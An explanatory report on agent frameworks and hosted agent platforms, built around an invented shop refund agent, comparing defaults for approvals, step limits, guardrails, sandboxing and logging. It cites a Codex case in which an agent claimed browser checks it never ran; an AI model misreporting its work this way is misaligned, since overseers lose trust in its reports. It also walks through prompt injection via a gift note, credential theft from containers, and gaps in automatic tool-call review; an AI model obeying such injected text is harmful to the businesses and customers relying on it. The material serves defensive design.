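# Agent frameworks and cloud agent platforms: what they make easier and what oversight they leave to developers

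## What are agent frameworks and cloud agent platforms?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next one. For example, where a chatbot might explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can look up the order and issue the refund. An agent framework is a software library that supplies components for building agents, and it runs wherever the developer puts it, such as on a laptop or a company's own servers. LangChain is among the most popular. A cloud agent platform, such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore or Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, is a hosted service that runs agents for its customers and adds storage, isolation, credential management, logging and scaling.

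These products save developers from writing the same supporting code for every agent. The developer, meaning the person or firm that builds and deploys the agent, still has to decide what the agent may do, when a person must approve first, and who checks afterwards. How much is left to the developer depends on which parts a product supplies, all of which attach to one simple loop.

### The agent loop

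A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary code around it turns that text into actions.

Take an invented online shop that builds a refund agent. The shop gives it three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund and one sends an email. Each tool is a function in the shop's code, with a name, a description in plain English and a list of the arguments it needs. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. (All numbers in the example are illustrative.)

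1. The program sends the model the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments: here, the order lookup with the number 4417.
3. The program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The kettle cost €40 and arrived six days ago.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which now requests a refund of €40 and, one round later, an email to the customer. The program runs each function and adds each result.
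5. On its fourth turn the model returns plain text with no tool call. The loop ends, and the program shows the customer the text.

LangChain's *create_agent*, the reference page for its agent-building function, describes the same cycle, and other frameworks differ little. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, which documents an open-source framework from Amazon, explains that each model response includes a stop reason. "Tool use" makes the program run the tools and continue the loop, and "end turn" ends it.

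The model only writes a request, and the shop's code executes it with whatever authority the shop's payment key carries. A check on refunds therefore has to run between the request and its execution, or inside the refund function. Frameworks let developers add this check as middleware, which is code that runs at fixed points in the agent's loop, such as just before a tool runs. LangChain supplies middleware that pauses the agent until a person approves, edits or rejects a proposed tool call, but the developer has to add it. The company sums up an agent as a model plus a "harness", its term for the prompt, tools and middleware around the loop.

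The loop also needs a way to stop if the model never gives a final answer. LangChain's function stops the loop after 9,999 steps by default, and LangChain advises a lower limit for agents in production. The kettle refund takes seven steps (four model calls and three tool runs).

A second weakness comes from how the conversation grows. Prompt injection is text in a message, document or web page that leads the model to follow instructions its operator did not give. Suppose the customer had typed into the order's gift-note field that shop policy now allows refunds of €400. The lookup in step 3 would then pass that sentence to the model along with the price. The model may well ignore it, but the labels that distinguish the shop's instructions from a tool's result can't guarantee this, because they are only more input to the same model.

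Many tasks don't need an agent. Microsoft advises developers to write an ordinary function instead if one can handle the task. The shop could put "full refund for damaged goods within 30 days" into a few lines of code. A model is more useful for reading a rambling complaint and working out which order it concerns, because that is harder to write down as rules. Many products therefore also support workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps and uses a model only inside some of them.

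### Four kinds of product

Code frameworks are libraries that a programmer imports. LangChain and LangGraph come from the same company, and agents written in LangChain run on LangGraph. Runkle (2025), in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, recommends LangChain for shipping quickly with the standard loop, and LangGraph for long-running processes and for work that mixes fixed steps with an agent's choices. LangGraph saves the agent's state, so an agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a refund can resume where it stopped. LangGraph is harder to learn, as the company's co-founder Chase (2025) acknowledges in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*. Runkle still recommends it over LangChain, the quicker product, for sensitive workflows, which need more human oversight. LangChain's middleware can also hold a refund for approval.

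Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of its Agent Framework on 3 April 2026, with connectors to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It succeeds two older Microsoft projects, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, and Microsoft now urges users of both to migrate. OpenAI's counterpart is the Agents SDK (software development kit). OpenAI says it includes guardrails, which are checks that can block or change an agent's inputs and outputs, as well as ways to involve humans and a built-in record of each run. In April, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced an update that added support for sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, networks and systems the agent's code can reach. Other frameworks include Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and CrewAI, which organises several agents into a crew with separate roles.

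With a framework alone, the developer still has to find a computer for the loop to run on and keep it running. Hosted runtimes take over that job. AgentCore runs agents that developers have written with a framework of their choice. Claude Managed Agents takes on more, since Anthropic runs the harness as well and the developer supplies the instructions and tools. Google sells hosting of its own, and Microsoft offers hosted agents in its Foundry Agent Service, a feature still in preview when Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026) appeared in April. (Foundry went by the name Azure AI Foundry in mid-2025, so older guides to it can mislead.)

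OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* distinguishes the first two kinds of product by who runs the harness. With the Agents SDK, "your application runs the harness"; the alternative is to let OpenAI manage it. This matters for oversight because whoever runs the harness controls the step where a tool call is executed and usually holds the first copy of the record.

Visual builders let people assemble an agent from menus and diagrams with little or no code. Current examples include Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. OpenAI released its own, Agent Builder, on 6 October 2025. AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* describes it as a visual canvas for multi-step workflows. In June 2026, OpenAI added a notice to its launch announcement, *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), saying that Agent Builder and Evals, its testing product, would no longer be available on the platform from 30 November 2026. This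 gave users just under six months to move their workflows and test cases. OpenAI directed those who wanted to keep their workflows as code to the Agents SDK, and others to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT.

The fourth kind, tools for tracing and evaluation, began as an add-on to the software that runs the agent. LangSmith, LangChain's commercial product, records a trace of each run, which lists the model calls, tool calls and results in time order. It also helps developers score what the agent did. LangChain designed it to work with any framework or none.

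These groups increasingly overlap. *LangChain sammelt 300 Mio. US-Dollar ein*, the German version of LangChain's press release of 13 November 2026, lists a service that hosts agents, the older testing and monitoring tools, and a gateway for controlling which tools a company's agents may use, all under the LangSmith name. Microsoft sells something in all four groups. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and it is more useful to know who runs the loop and who can halt a tool call.

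### LangChain's history

LangChain's history shows how the blurring happened. Chase (2024), in *LangChain's Second Birthday*, dates the release of the first package to 24 October 2022. It was a side project that gathered patterns he had seen other people use to build with language models, and he thinks it was about 800 lines of Python. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later, interest grew rapidly, and in February 2023 Chase and Ankush Gola founded a company around the package.

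By that summer developers were complaining. New releases broke their code, the package sent models prompts that developers could not easily see, and the ready-made interfaces that made it easy to start were hard to customise for production. Chase now says that the early package gave up power for ease of use. The hidden prompts were the most important problem, because a developer who doesn't know what instructions a model receives is badly placed to supervise what it does. The company released a beta of LangSmith the same summer to let developers see what went into each model call. In early 2024 it released LangGraph, which Chase describes as having no hidden prompts.

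LangChain 1.0 and LangGraph 1.0 came out in October 2025. (Chase wrote on 20 October that LangChain 1.0 was out that day, but Runkle's fuller announcement is dated 22 October.) The company rebuilt LangChain around the tool-calling loop, built it on top of LangGraph, and added middleware, which gave developers back some of the control the early version had taken away.

Chase reported 80 million downloads a month for LangChain at that point and a community of more than a million developers, and Runkle gave 90 million downloads in the announcement for the two frameworks. Download counts overstate the use of any software library because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The counts also don't measure how many agents are running or what those agents may do. The press release's figure of more than 7,000 organisations on LangSmith is closer to a count of customers, but it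 also comes from the company.

LangChain (2025) announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and in November 2026 it raised $300 million at $3 billion. Bort, in *AI agent startup LangChain hits $3B valuation*, explains that the first LangChain handled tasks that were difficult for early models, such as searching the web or querying a database. The company turned to managing agents once the model companies shipped harnesses that did those tasks competently. Chase dates the change earlier and attributes it to quality problems that developers were already having in 2023. The two explanations are compatible. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, quotes Chase on what LangChain can still sell: "The agent's behavior is the hard part to control."

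### The parties behind one agent

Several parties influence that behaviour. For the refund agent, they are as follows. "Vendor" means whoever maintains the framework or operates the platform.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (trains and serves the model) | Whatever the program sends with each request: instructions, tool descriptions, the customer's message, order details | The model's behaviour, and how long a given version stays available |
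| Vendor | With a framework on the shop's own servers, only what tracing or telemetry sends back; with a platform, the runs it hosts, within the terms of its contract | The code, the default settings and the life of the product |
| Makers of connected tools (the payment company, the email service) | The calls that reach their own service, with amounts or addresses | What the tool does, and sometimes the description that the model receives |
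| Developer (the shop) | The whole run apart from the model's inner workings, if it keeps traces | The choice of model, the instructions, tools, permissions, limits and approvals |
| End user (the customer) | The replies and the email | The text she writes |

Only the shop can both see the whole run and change most of it. The model provider receives the order details but can't tell from them whether €40 is the right amount under the shop's policy. The payment company sees a valid instruction to pay €40 but not the customer's message.

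One company can appear in several rows. If the shop uses the Agents SDK with an OpenAI model, OpenAI is both vendor and model provider. Vendors are less willing to take responsibility for what other companies supply. Microsoft tells users of its Agent Framework that they connect third-party servers, agents and code at their own risk, and that they are responsible for ensuring suitable permissions, boundaries and approvals are in place.

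Developers can most easily lose track of whose code is running when they use connected tools. LangChain, for example, offers hundreds of integrations with outside services. Mhangami (2025), in *Microsoft and LangChain*, reports that Microsoft's security team reviewed the project and found several security issues in two optional packages, one for third-party integrations and one for experiments. Mhangami worried that customers might use these packages without knowing that they differ from the core. Microsoft has since supplied engineering time to help fix the problems.

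The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools on outside servers. A tool's maker runs a server that lists and describes the tool's functions, and an agent can discover them while it runs, without a connector written for that service. This also lets the tool's maker change part of what the model reads. If a payment company rewords the description of its refund function, for example, the model in a shop's agent may receive the new wording on the agent's next run, even though the shop has changed nothing.

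## How do they shorten the way from prototype to production?

Agent frameworks and platforms save developers work in getting an agent to run, testing it, and keeping it running once customers depend on it. They probably save the most work in production, where developers would otherwise have to build a good deal of infrastructure, although the saving is easiest to see in the prototype.

### The prototype

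With a framework, the refund agent takes a few lines. In pseudocode:

```
agent = create_agent(
    model = "any-supported-model",
    instructions = "Help customers whose goods arrived damaged.",
    tools = [look_up_order, issue_refund, send_email])

agent.run("The kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked.")
```

The shop still writes the three functions. The framework turns each one into a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the function's name and arguments, and then runs the loop. Without a framework, the loop isn't much longer:

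```
conversation = [instructions, customer_message]
repeat:
    reply = call_model(conversation, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply.text
    result = run_function(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
    add result to conversation
```

A programmer could write a basic program that lets a model call tools in an afternoon, but handling everything that can go wrong takes longer. For example, the model may return arguments that the program can't read, or a payment service may time out. Model providers also use different formats for tool calls, so a developer who wants to compare models from two companies has to write code for both formats. Frameworks supply this code, along with connectors to common outside services.

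Changing models then takes one edited line, but the translation can fail without warning. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) describes a case in Microsoft's AutoGen in which a Gemini model responded only to the last of several system messages, which carry a developer's standing instructions. If the shop had put its refund policy in an earlier message, the policy would have stopped working when the shop switched to Gemini. AutoGen's maintainers fixed the bug by merging the messages into one.

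Neither piece of pseudocode checks the size of a refund, so both would pass on a request for €4,000.

### Testing

Once the prototype can handle the kettle complaint, the shop needs to know how it will handle others. To find out, it needs software that records each run and replays it against a changed agent without moving any money, stores test cases with their expected outcomes, and runs two versions of the instructions on the same cases to compare the results. Tracing and evaluation products such as LangSmith provide much of this, so the shop doesn't have to write it all itself.

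DeVries (2026), in *Production is the New Prototype*, gives two examples from LangChain's conference in May 2026. LATAM Airlines runs an agent with 4,000 daily users and traced its runs from the first day. The design has changed substantially since launch, and DeVries reports that the team couldn't have made those changes without traces showing where the system broke. (He manages a consultancy that builds agents for clients, and the speakers were guests of a company that sells tracing.)

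Lyft tested its agent with a language model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 90% of these simulated conversations but then did poorly with real riders. The simulated customers were polite, patient and detailed, while real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. To make the tests more realistic, Lyft had to train a model on riders' actual words and define characters such as "Refund Seeker". Software can make it much quicker to run many test conversations, but someone still has to find out how customers talk.

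### Checkpointing

The prototype keeps its conversation in the memory of one running program. If the machine restarts after the refund but before the email, the run is lost. Checkpointing prevents this by saving the agent's state after each step:

```
state = load(run_id) or new_state(customer_message)
while state is not finished:
    state = do_next_step(state)    # one model call or one tool run
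    save(run_id, state)
```

The state holds the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and the next step. The program saves it under the run's identifier in a database outside the agent's process, so a different machine can resume the run.

Suppose a manager at the shop must approve every refund. The kettle run takes seven steps, and the third is the model call that returns a request for a €40 refund. The program saves the state, marks it as waiting for approval and shuts down, so nothing has to run while the manager is away. When she approves the refund two days later, the program loads the state, runs the refund function as step four and continues to the email. After a crash, the program likewise loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the unfinished step. A developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint and try different instructions from there to find out where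 a run went wrong.

However, the shop can still pay twice. If the machine crashes after the payment company sends the €40 but before the program reaches *save*, the last checkpoint won't include the refund, so the program will issue it again when it restarts. Checkpointing alone can't prevent this, because the payment and the saved state are in separate systems. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop sends with each payment so that the payment company can recognise and ignore a repeat. The shop has to add the key to its own refund function.

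The saved state may also be out of date after a long pause. The customer might have recovered her money through her bank while the manager was away. The refund function should check the order again just before paying, even though the agent looked it up two days earlier.

Saved state can be less complete than it looks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) found that some frameworks keep temporary data in local memory by default, so a restart erases the conversation history. Zhang's team reproduced a bug in LangChain in which saved chat messages lost the details of their tool calls. A refund agent restored from such a history might have no record that it had requested a refund. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the bug but, instead of fixing it, suggested that developers move to newer memory components in LangGraph.

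### The architecture of Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service stores a log of every event separately from the program that runs the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains the design, and businessdatasolutions' *Anthropic Engineering — Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) dates that account to 8 April 2026.

Anthropic first put all the parts of an agent into one container, a sealed package holding a program and its files. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to find the cause, because a bug in the harness, a network fault and a failed container all looked the same from outside. They could have looked inside the container, but it often held customers' data. It also held credentials, so an attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment and pass on what it found.

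The current design has three separate parts. The harness calls Claude and routes Claude's tool calls. The sandbox is where Claude runs code and edits files. The session is an append-only log, so programs can add events but can't alter earlier ones. If the shop ran its refund agent on the service, a complaint would go through it roughly as follows.

1. The customer's message goes into the session log. A harness reads the log and calls Claude. There is no sandbox yet, because Claude hasn't needed one.
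2. Claude requests the order lookup, and the harness records the request. If the shop has connected the lookup through MCP, the call goes to a proxy. The proxy takes the shop's credentials from a vault and contacts the order system, so neither the harness nor Claude sees the credentials.
3. The customer has attached a spreadsheet listing 60 damaged kettles, and Claude wants to run code to add up the prices. The harness creates a sandbox, sends the code there and gets text back. To the harness, the sandbox is just another tool.
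4. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. Claude can then decide to try again in a new sandbox.
5. If the harness dies, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and continues from the last event.

The log also helps when a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Harnesses usually summarise or delete older material, but it is hard to know which details the agent will need later. Managed Agents keeps the full events in the log, and the harness can fetch them again.

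The design also made the service faster. Anthropic's first version had to start a container before Claude could begin, even for sessions that never used one. Anthropic measured a drop of roughly 60% in the median wait for the first piece of a reply, and of more than 90% at the 95th percentile.

Keeping credentials in a vault protects the payment key from theft, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. If a prompt injection causes Claude to request a €400 refund, the proxy will fetch the real key and send the request unless the shop has set a limit. The double payment is also still possible, because a tool call that appears to have failed may have gone through, and the model can't check before retrying unless the tool can report what happened.

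Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a service in which customers configure an "agent" (a model with its instructions, tools and guardrails) and an "environment" (the sandbox with its network rules and installed software). Each run is a session that combines the two. When a session goes idle, the service checkpoints its container so the work can resume later. Customers can also schedule runs, or host the sandboxes themselves to keep the agent's code and files on their own systems.

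The service costs $0.08 per hour of active running time, plus normal model charges. An agent active continuously for 30 days would cost $57.60 before model charges. That is very little compared with the cost of a programmer's time, so the price is unlikely to make anyone hesitate before deploying an agent.

### Vendors' claims of time saved

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, claims that the service gets agents into production ten times faster, in "days rather than months". Its evidence is customers' accounts, including eight quotations. One customer reports cutting development time by a factor of ten. Another, Vibecode, says its users can set up infrastructure at least ten times faster, but that is only part of building an agent. A third reports a threefold speed-up for a meeting-preparation agent. Sentry and Atlassian both describe taking weeks instead of months,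 while Notion gives no figure for development time.

The headline is therefore near the top of the range reported by the customers Anthropic chose to quote. In those quotations, no customer gives the hours spent, describes the earlier project used for comparison or defines "production". These companies plausibly saved a lot of time, since they no longer had to do the substantial work of building sandboxes, credential storage and crash recovery. It is much less clear how much time a typical developer would save.

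Some of the figures measure how fast an agent works once built, rather than how long it took to build. For example, Anthropic later reported that an early Notion prototype cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes.

Toyota's claim is the most dramatic. According to DeVries, its speakers said that deploying an agent took six engineers six months before the company built an internal platform, and one engineer four days afterward. If everyone worked full time, that would cut engineering effort by a factor of almost 200, not counting the effort of building the platform. Toyota's teams had also been building the same chatbot separately, so some of the gain probably came from no longer duplicating work, which a company could achieve with almost any shared code.

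Wang and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't come from vendors. They collected 11,910 GitHub discussions from projects built on ten frameworks. More than 78% of developers in the discussions credited AutoGen or LangChain with making it quick to test a prototype. This supports the claim that frameworks speed up the first stage, but the developers were giving opinions about tools they had already chosen, and the study didn't time their work. A better test would be to have similar teams build the same agent with and without a framework, and measure the time until it passed the same checks.

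### What frameworks cost

A framework's layers of code help developers start quickly but can slow down later changes. In the discussions Wang and colleagues studied, about 42% of developers complained that LangChain's nested abstractions held them back on complex or unusual tasks, and some described going through seven layers of code to make a single change. The paper's percentages are rough because GPT-4-class models did part of the summarising and sorting, and some categories have different figures in different places. But Chase's account of LangChain's early years describes similar complaints, and many production teams write their own agent code.

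Hidden behaviour is a bigger problem for oversight. Zhang and colleagues studied 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, with two researchers classifying each one. Just over half were crashes or other visible errors, which developers at least notice. In 14 cases (3.4%) the framework silently ignored a developer's setting, and in 12 (2.9%) it produced incomplete or incorrect traces. These shares are small, but a developer who relies on a setting or trace for safety may not find out that it has failed.

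CrewAI's planning feature called OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini even when the developer had chosen a different company's model, and the documentation didn't mention this. The developer who reported the bug noticed it because the call failed without an OpenAI key. Developers who had a key set up would probably have seen no error, and would have been sending material to a company they hadn't chosen for the job.

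The true share of silent bugs is probably higher, because people can only report and fix bugs they notice. Maintainers added tests with 44% of all fixes, but with only 31% of fixes in the infrastructure layer, which includes monitoring.

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. They read 3,037 well-discussed reports and found 255 such bugs across two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI, and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. In 108 of them, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without any warning. The coding agents accounted for 89 of these silent errors. In LangChain, 37 of the 47 bugs were crashes and 5 were silent, while in CrewAI 14 of 36 were silent.

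In one Codex case, the agent gave a detailed account of checks it had run in a browser, but the harness had no record of any such tool calls. A refund agent could similarly tell a customer that her refund is on its way without having requested one. The shop would have to compare the reply with the trace to catch the mistake. Chen and colleagues also found that users often asked for guardrails in the harness, while maintainers tended to blame the model or respond slowly. A shop that reports such a bug may have to write its own check while it waits for a fix.

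Upgrades cause a large share of developers' everyday problems. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) classified 1,268 posts and code samples about bugs in agents, mainly from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Conflicting or missing software versions caused 62% of the bugs they categorized under libraries and interfaces. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents, had more than 140 releases in 2024, about one every two and a half days. Developers can avoid surprises by staying on one version, but then they miss security fixes.

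Version problems are common but fairly easy to solve. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to sort 3,191 Stack Overflow questions and 64,098 GitHub issues by topic, and checked samples by hand. Installation and version conflicts were the largest topic on Stack Overflow, at 21.9% of questions, and among the quickest to resolve. On GitHub, the hardest topics included coordinating agents and "policy and template enforcement", which covers guardrails and validation rules. The latter also includes ordinary problems with output formats, so the finding doesn't show that guardrails in particular are hard to get right, but it does suggest that developers will spend longer making an agent follow rules than installing it.

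None of these studies shows that agents built with frameworks have more bugs than agents built without them. A team that writes its own agent loop will also introduce bugs, and its code will have fewer users to find them.

Hosted platforms also tie the developer to one vendor. Anthropic built Managed Agents specifically for Claude and stores the session histories on its own servers. Even if a customer hosts the sandboxes, Anthropic runs the agent loop. The vendor can withdraw the product, as OpenAI decided to do with Agent Builder.

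An agent that depends on a platform can also change while the developer does nothing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish its work as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless. Anthropic now makes these adjustments for its customers, which saves them tedious work but also lets Anthropic change the program between the model and the shop's refund function. Anthropic advises customers to rerun their evaluations when they move to a new model, but this only helps customers who have written evaluations.

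### Does easier building lead to less careful deployment?

Frameworks and platforms remove a lot of programming, but the decisions about what an agent may do take as long as before. For the refund agent, the work divides roughly like this:

| Task | What the product can take over | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting tools | The loop, schemas and many connectors | Decide which tools the agent needs |
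| Handling the payment key | Storage outside the sandbox | Decide how much the agent may refund |
| Getting approval | Saving the run while it waits | Decide which refunds need approval, and give someone time to read them |
| Testing | Running the cases and comparing results | Write cases that resemble real complaints |
| Keeping records | Logging every call and result | Read the logs and act on them |

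The work in the last column depends on how many tools the agent has and how much damage they can do, so it doesn't shrink when the code gets shorter. Suppose the shop once needed 60 days to build an agent and 10 to set limits, write tests and review trial runs. If a platform reduces the building time to 6 days, the safety work goes from a seventh of the project to well over half. A manager who has heard that agents take days to deploy will be tempted to cut the safety work.

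Slow projects also give people more chances to object. Six engineers working for six months are likely to have some awkward conversations about what happens if the agent gets something wrong, but one engineer working for four days may not.

On the other hand, a platform can be safer than what a hurried team would build. Few small companies would design a credential vault as carefully as Anthropic has. Toyota's teams had no shared security standards before the company built its platform, and a central platform at least gives a company one place to set them. Developers could also spend the time they save on better tests, though Anthropic reports that its customers spend it on managing context and tailoring the experience to users, and doesn't mention oversight.

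The strongest reason to expect less careful deployment is that easier tools let less experienced people build agents. Anthropic's quickstart lets someone describe an agent in plain language and deploy it within minutes. Some of its users could not have built an agent before, and they are less likely to know about prompt injection or double payments. For an experienced team, these tools could easily make deployment more careful.

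The studies of bugs and complaints can't test this inference, because they record problems with the software, not how carefully developers deployed it. Testing it would require comparing what similar agents built with and without these products are allowed to do, which of their actions need approval and how thoroughly their developers tested them. Until someone does that, the inference is plausible for newcomers but unproven for developers in general.

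## What do vendors leave to the developer?

By default, the main frameworks let an agent carry out any tool call the model requests. In their documentation, vendors tell developers to limit the agent's permissions, check its tool calls and protect customers' data themselves.

### Default settings

The table compares six products, including Vercel's AI SDK (a framework from a web-hosting company) and Agenta (a platform for building agents). The main sources on approval are Anthropic's *Permission policies*, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, Vercel's *Tool Approvals* and Agenta's *Control what an agent can do*. The LangChain, OpenAI and Anthropic settings are mostly from November 2026, and Microsoft's are from March 2026. A dash means the vendor's guidance on approvals and safety gives no default.

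| Product | Do tools run without approval? | Limits on steps or use | Guardrails | Isolation of code | Recording of message content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | None on text length or request rates | The developer adds checks | — | Off until the developer turns it on |
| LangChain | Yes | 9,999 steps | The developer adds middleware | The developer adds a sandbox | With LangSmith, the developer must mask personal data |
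| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | 10 turns (JavaScript version) | The developer adds them | Only with a separate type of agent | On, in traces sent to OpenAI |
| Claude Managed Agents | Built-in tools yes, MCP tools no | — | Automatic review of tool calls is optional | Sandbox for built-in tools | On, until the customer deletes the transcript |
| Vercel AI SDK | Yes | — | The developer writes rules for allowing or denying calls | — | — |
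| Agenta | Yes | — | Optional policy that asks before any write | — | — |

Suppose the shop keeps the default settings, and a sentence hidden in a gift note leads the model to request a refund of €400 for the €40 kettle. With the Microsoft, LangChain, OpenAI or Vercel framework, the refund function runs and sends the money unless the shop's own code checks the amount. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a tool waits for a person only if the developer has marked it as needing approval. Strands Agents likewise relies on an approval handler that the developer adds.

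In Claude Managed Agents, the outcome depends on how the shop connected the refund tool. If the shop used MCP, the session pauses until someone answers. Anthropic chose this default so that tools newly added to an outside server can't run without approval. If the refund tool is a custom tool, which runs in the shop's own application, Anthropic passes the request to that application and lets the shop decide. A hurried developer could easily write an application that runs every request it receives.

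Anthropic's built-in tools include a shell, in which the agent can run commands on a computer. The tools need no approval, and according to Anthropic's *Tools*, all of them are on once the developer includes the toolset. They run inside a sandbox, which reduces the risk.

Step limits vary widely. OpenAI describes its ten-turn default as a safety limit, and an agent that exceeds it stops with an error. LangChain's limit of 9,999 steps is so high that it would rarely stop an agent in time. LangChain seems to have raised it, since UK59 reported hitting a limit of 25 steps with the same function in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, a question on the company's forum. A low limit interrupts agents that are working properly on long tasks, and *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, LangChain's help page for this error, recommends raising the limit for complex agents.

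If the refund agent got stuck repeating a refund of, say, €40, once per model call, OpenAI's default would stop it after about ten refunds, or €400. LangChain's would allow almost 5,000, or nearly €200,000. Neither default limits spending, because a model can request several tool calls in one turn, so the shop needs a separate cap on the amount refunded.

The vendors also differ on whether to record messages and tool calls by default. Microsoft leaves their full text out of its telemetry unless the developer chooses to include it, and warns against doing so in production. This protects customers' privacy, but a shop that follows the advice has to keep its own record if it wants to know why the agent refunded €400. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* says that tracing is on by default in the company's framework and that a trace usually includes tool calls and their outputs. In the framework's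 code on GitHub, the setting for including potentially sensitive data also defaults to true. A shop using this framework therefore gets a useful record without doing anything, but it also sends customers' order details to OpenAI's dashboard, perhaps without realising.

Anthropic keeps Managed Agents transcripts until the customer deletes them. Its zero-retention option isn't available unless customers host the service themselves, and the service isn't eligible for use under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. A clinic building an appointment agent would need to know this before patients use it.

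### Gaps in the optional controls

Developers who turn on the available controls can still leave gaps. In the Agents SDK, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop has one agent that sorts complaints and a second that handles refunds, an input guardrail would check the customer's message to the first agent but wouldn't run again when the second took over. OpenAI therefore advises developers to supplement these guardrails with checks next to the tool that performs the action.

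Approval settings also have gaps, which differ by product. Anthropic's settings cover tools that run on its own servers but not custom tools. Vercel's cover tools that its framework runs but not those the model provider runs. OpenAI's don't cover its hosted shell. Each vendor can pause only the calls that pass through its approval code, so a developer who combines custom functions with hosted tools has to check which setting applies to each tool.

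Developers can still make important mistakes after turning on a safeguard such as Anthropic's optional automatic review. Anthropic's server reviews each tool call and runs it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. The server treats messages sent on the user's behalf as evidence of what the user wants, which can lead it to allow a call it would otherwise block. This makes sense when the user is the developer, but a refund agent's messages come from customers, and a customer's request for €400 could lead the server to allow the refund. Anthropic warns of this risk and tells developers to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let such a user run unreviewed.

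Changes to an agent's permission policies apply only to new sessions. If the shop noticed the €400 refunds and set the refund tool to require approval, it would still have to deal with the conversations already under way, where the agent could issue refunds without approval.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer called Auto-review. OpenAI tells developers who use its Agents SDK that their applications don't inherit Auto-review and that they need to add review and enforcement to their own harness.

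### Vendors' statements of responsibility

Cloud companies have long published shared responsibility models, which divide security duties between the company and its customers. Agent vendors now publish them too. Under the one for LangSmith, LangChain secures the platform, and customers secure their usage, their data and "the agents you build".

LangChain is responsible for encrypting customers' data, making daily backups, and undergoing annual outside audits and penetration tests. It is also responsible for fixing confirmed critical vulnerabilities in less than two weeks and high-severity ones within 30 days. Customers must give each employee no more access than they need, remove people who leave, rotate their keys, and keep payment-card data off the platform. They must also remove personal data before sending anything to LangSmith, and secure the machines on which they run LangChain's code.

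Almost everything on the two lists would also apply to an online accounting service. LangChain and the shop could carry out every specific duty on them, and the agent could still refund €400 for a €40 kettle. Only the phrase "the agents you build" covers what the agent does with the shop's money, and it makes the shop entirely responsible for it.

LangChain's security policy for its frameworks deals more directly with agents. It tells developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way their permissions allow. If a database password allows deletion, for example, the developer should assume the model may delete data. To apply this rule, the shop doesn't have to predict what the model will do. It only has to look at what its payment key can do. Suppose the key can refund any of the past year's 20,000 orders, which averaged €40. The shop should then assume that the agent could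 pay out €800,000, however firmly its instructions forbid this. If the payment company offers a key with a daily limit of €500, the shop can reduce the possible loss to €500 a day. (These figures are again illustrative.)

LangChain recommends using read-only credentials and sandboxes where they suit the task, and combining several protections because any one may fail. It also suggests that developers consider talking to their company's security team, but the people who most need that advice may be working alone.

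Microsoft also calls security a shared responsibility. It supplies the building blocks of an agent, and developers validate inputs, secure the flow of data and configure tools. Its framework doesn't manage authentication or encryption for the outside services an agent uses. Microsoft's most useful instruction is to treat the arguments in a tool call as untrusted, like anything a stranger types into a web form. Before paying, the refund function should check that the order exists, belongs to this customer and cost at least as much as the refund. These checks take a few lines of code and would stop the €400 refund whatever the model had read.

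Some of Microsoft's other instructions take more expertise to follow. Developers must never put customers' text into system messages, which carry the most authority with the model. They must also protect saved sessions, because an attacker who can edit one could relabel a customer's message as an instruction from the shop, and the agent would resume with the forged instruction in place. The shop relies on this kind of saved state during its two-day wait for a manager's approval.

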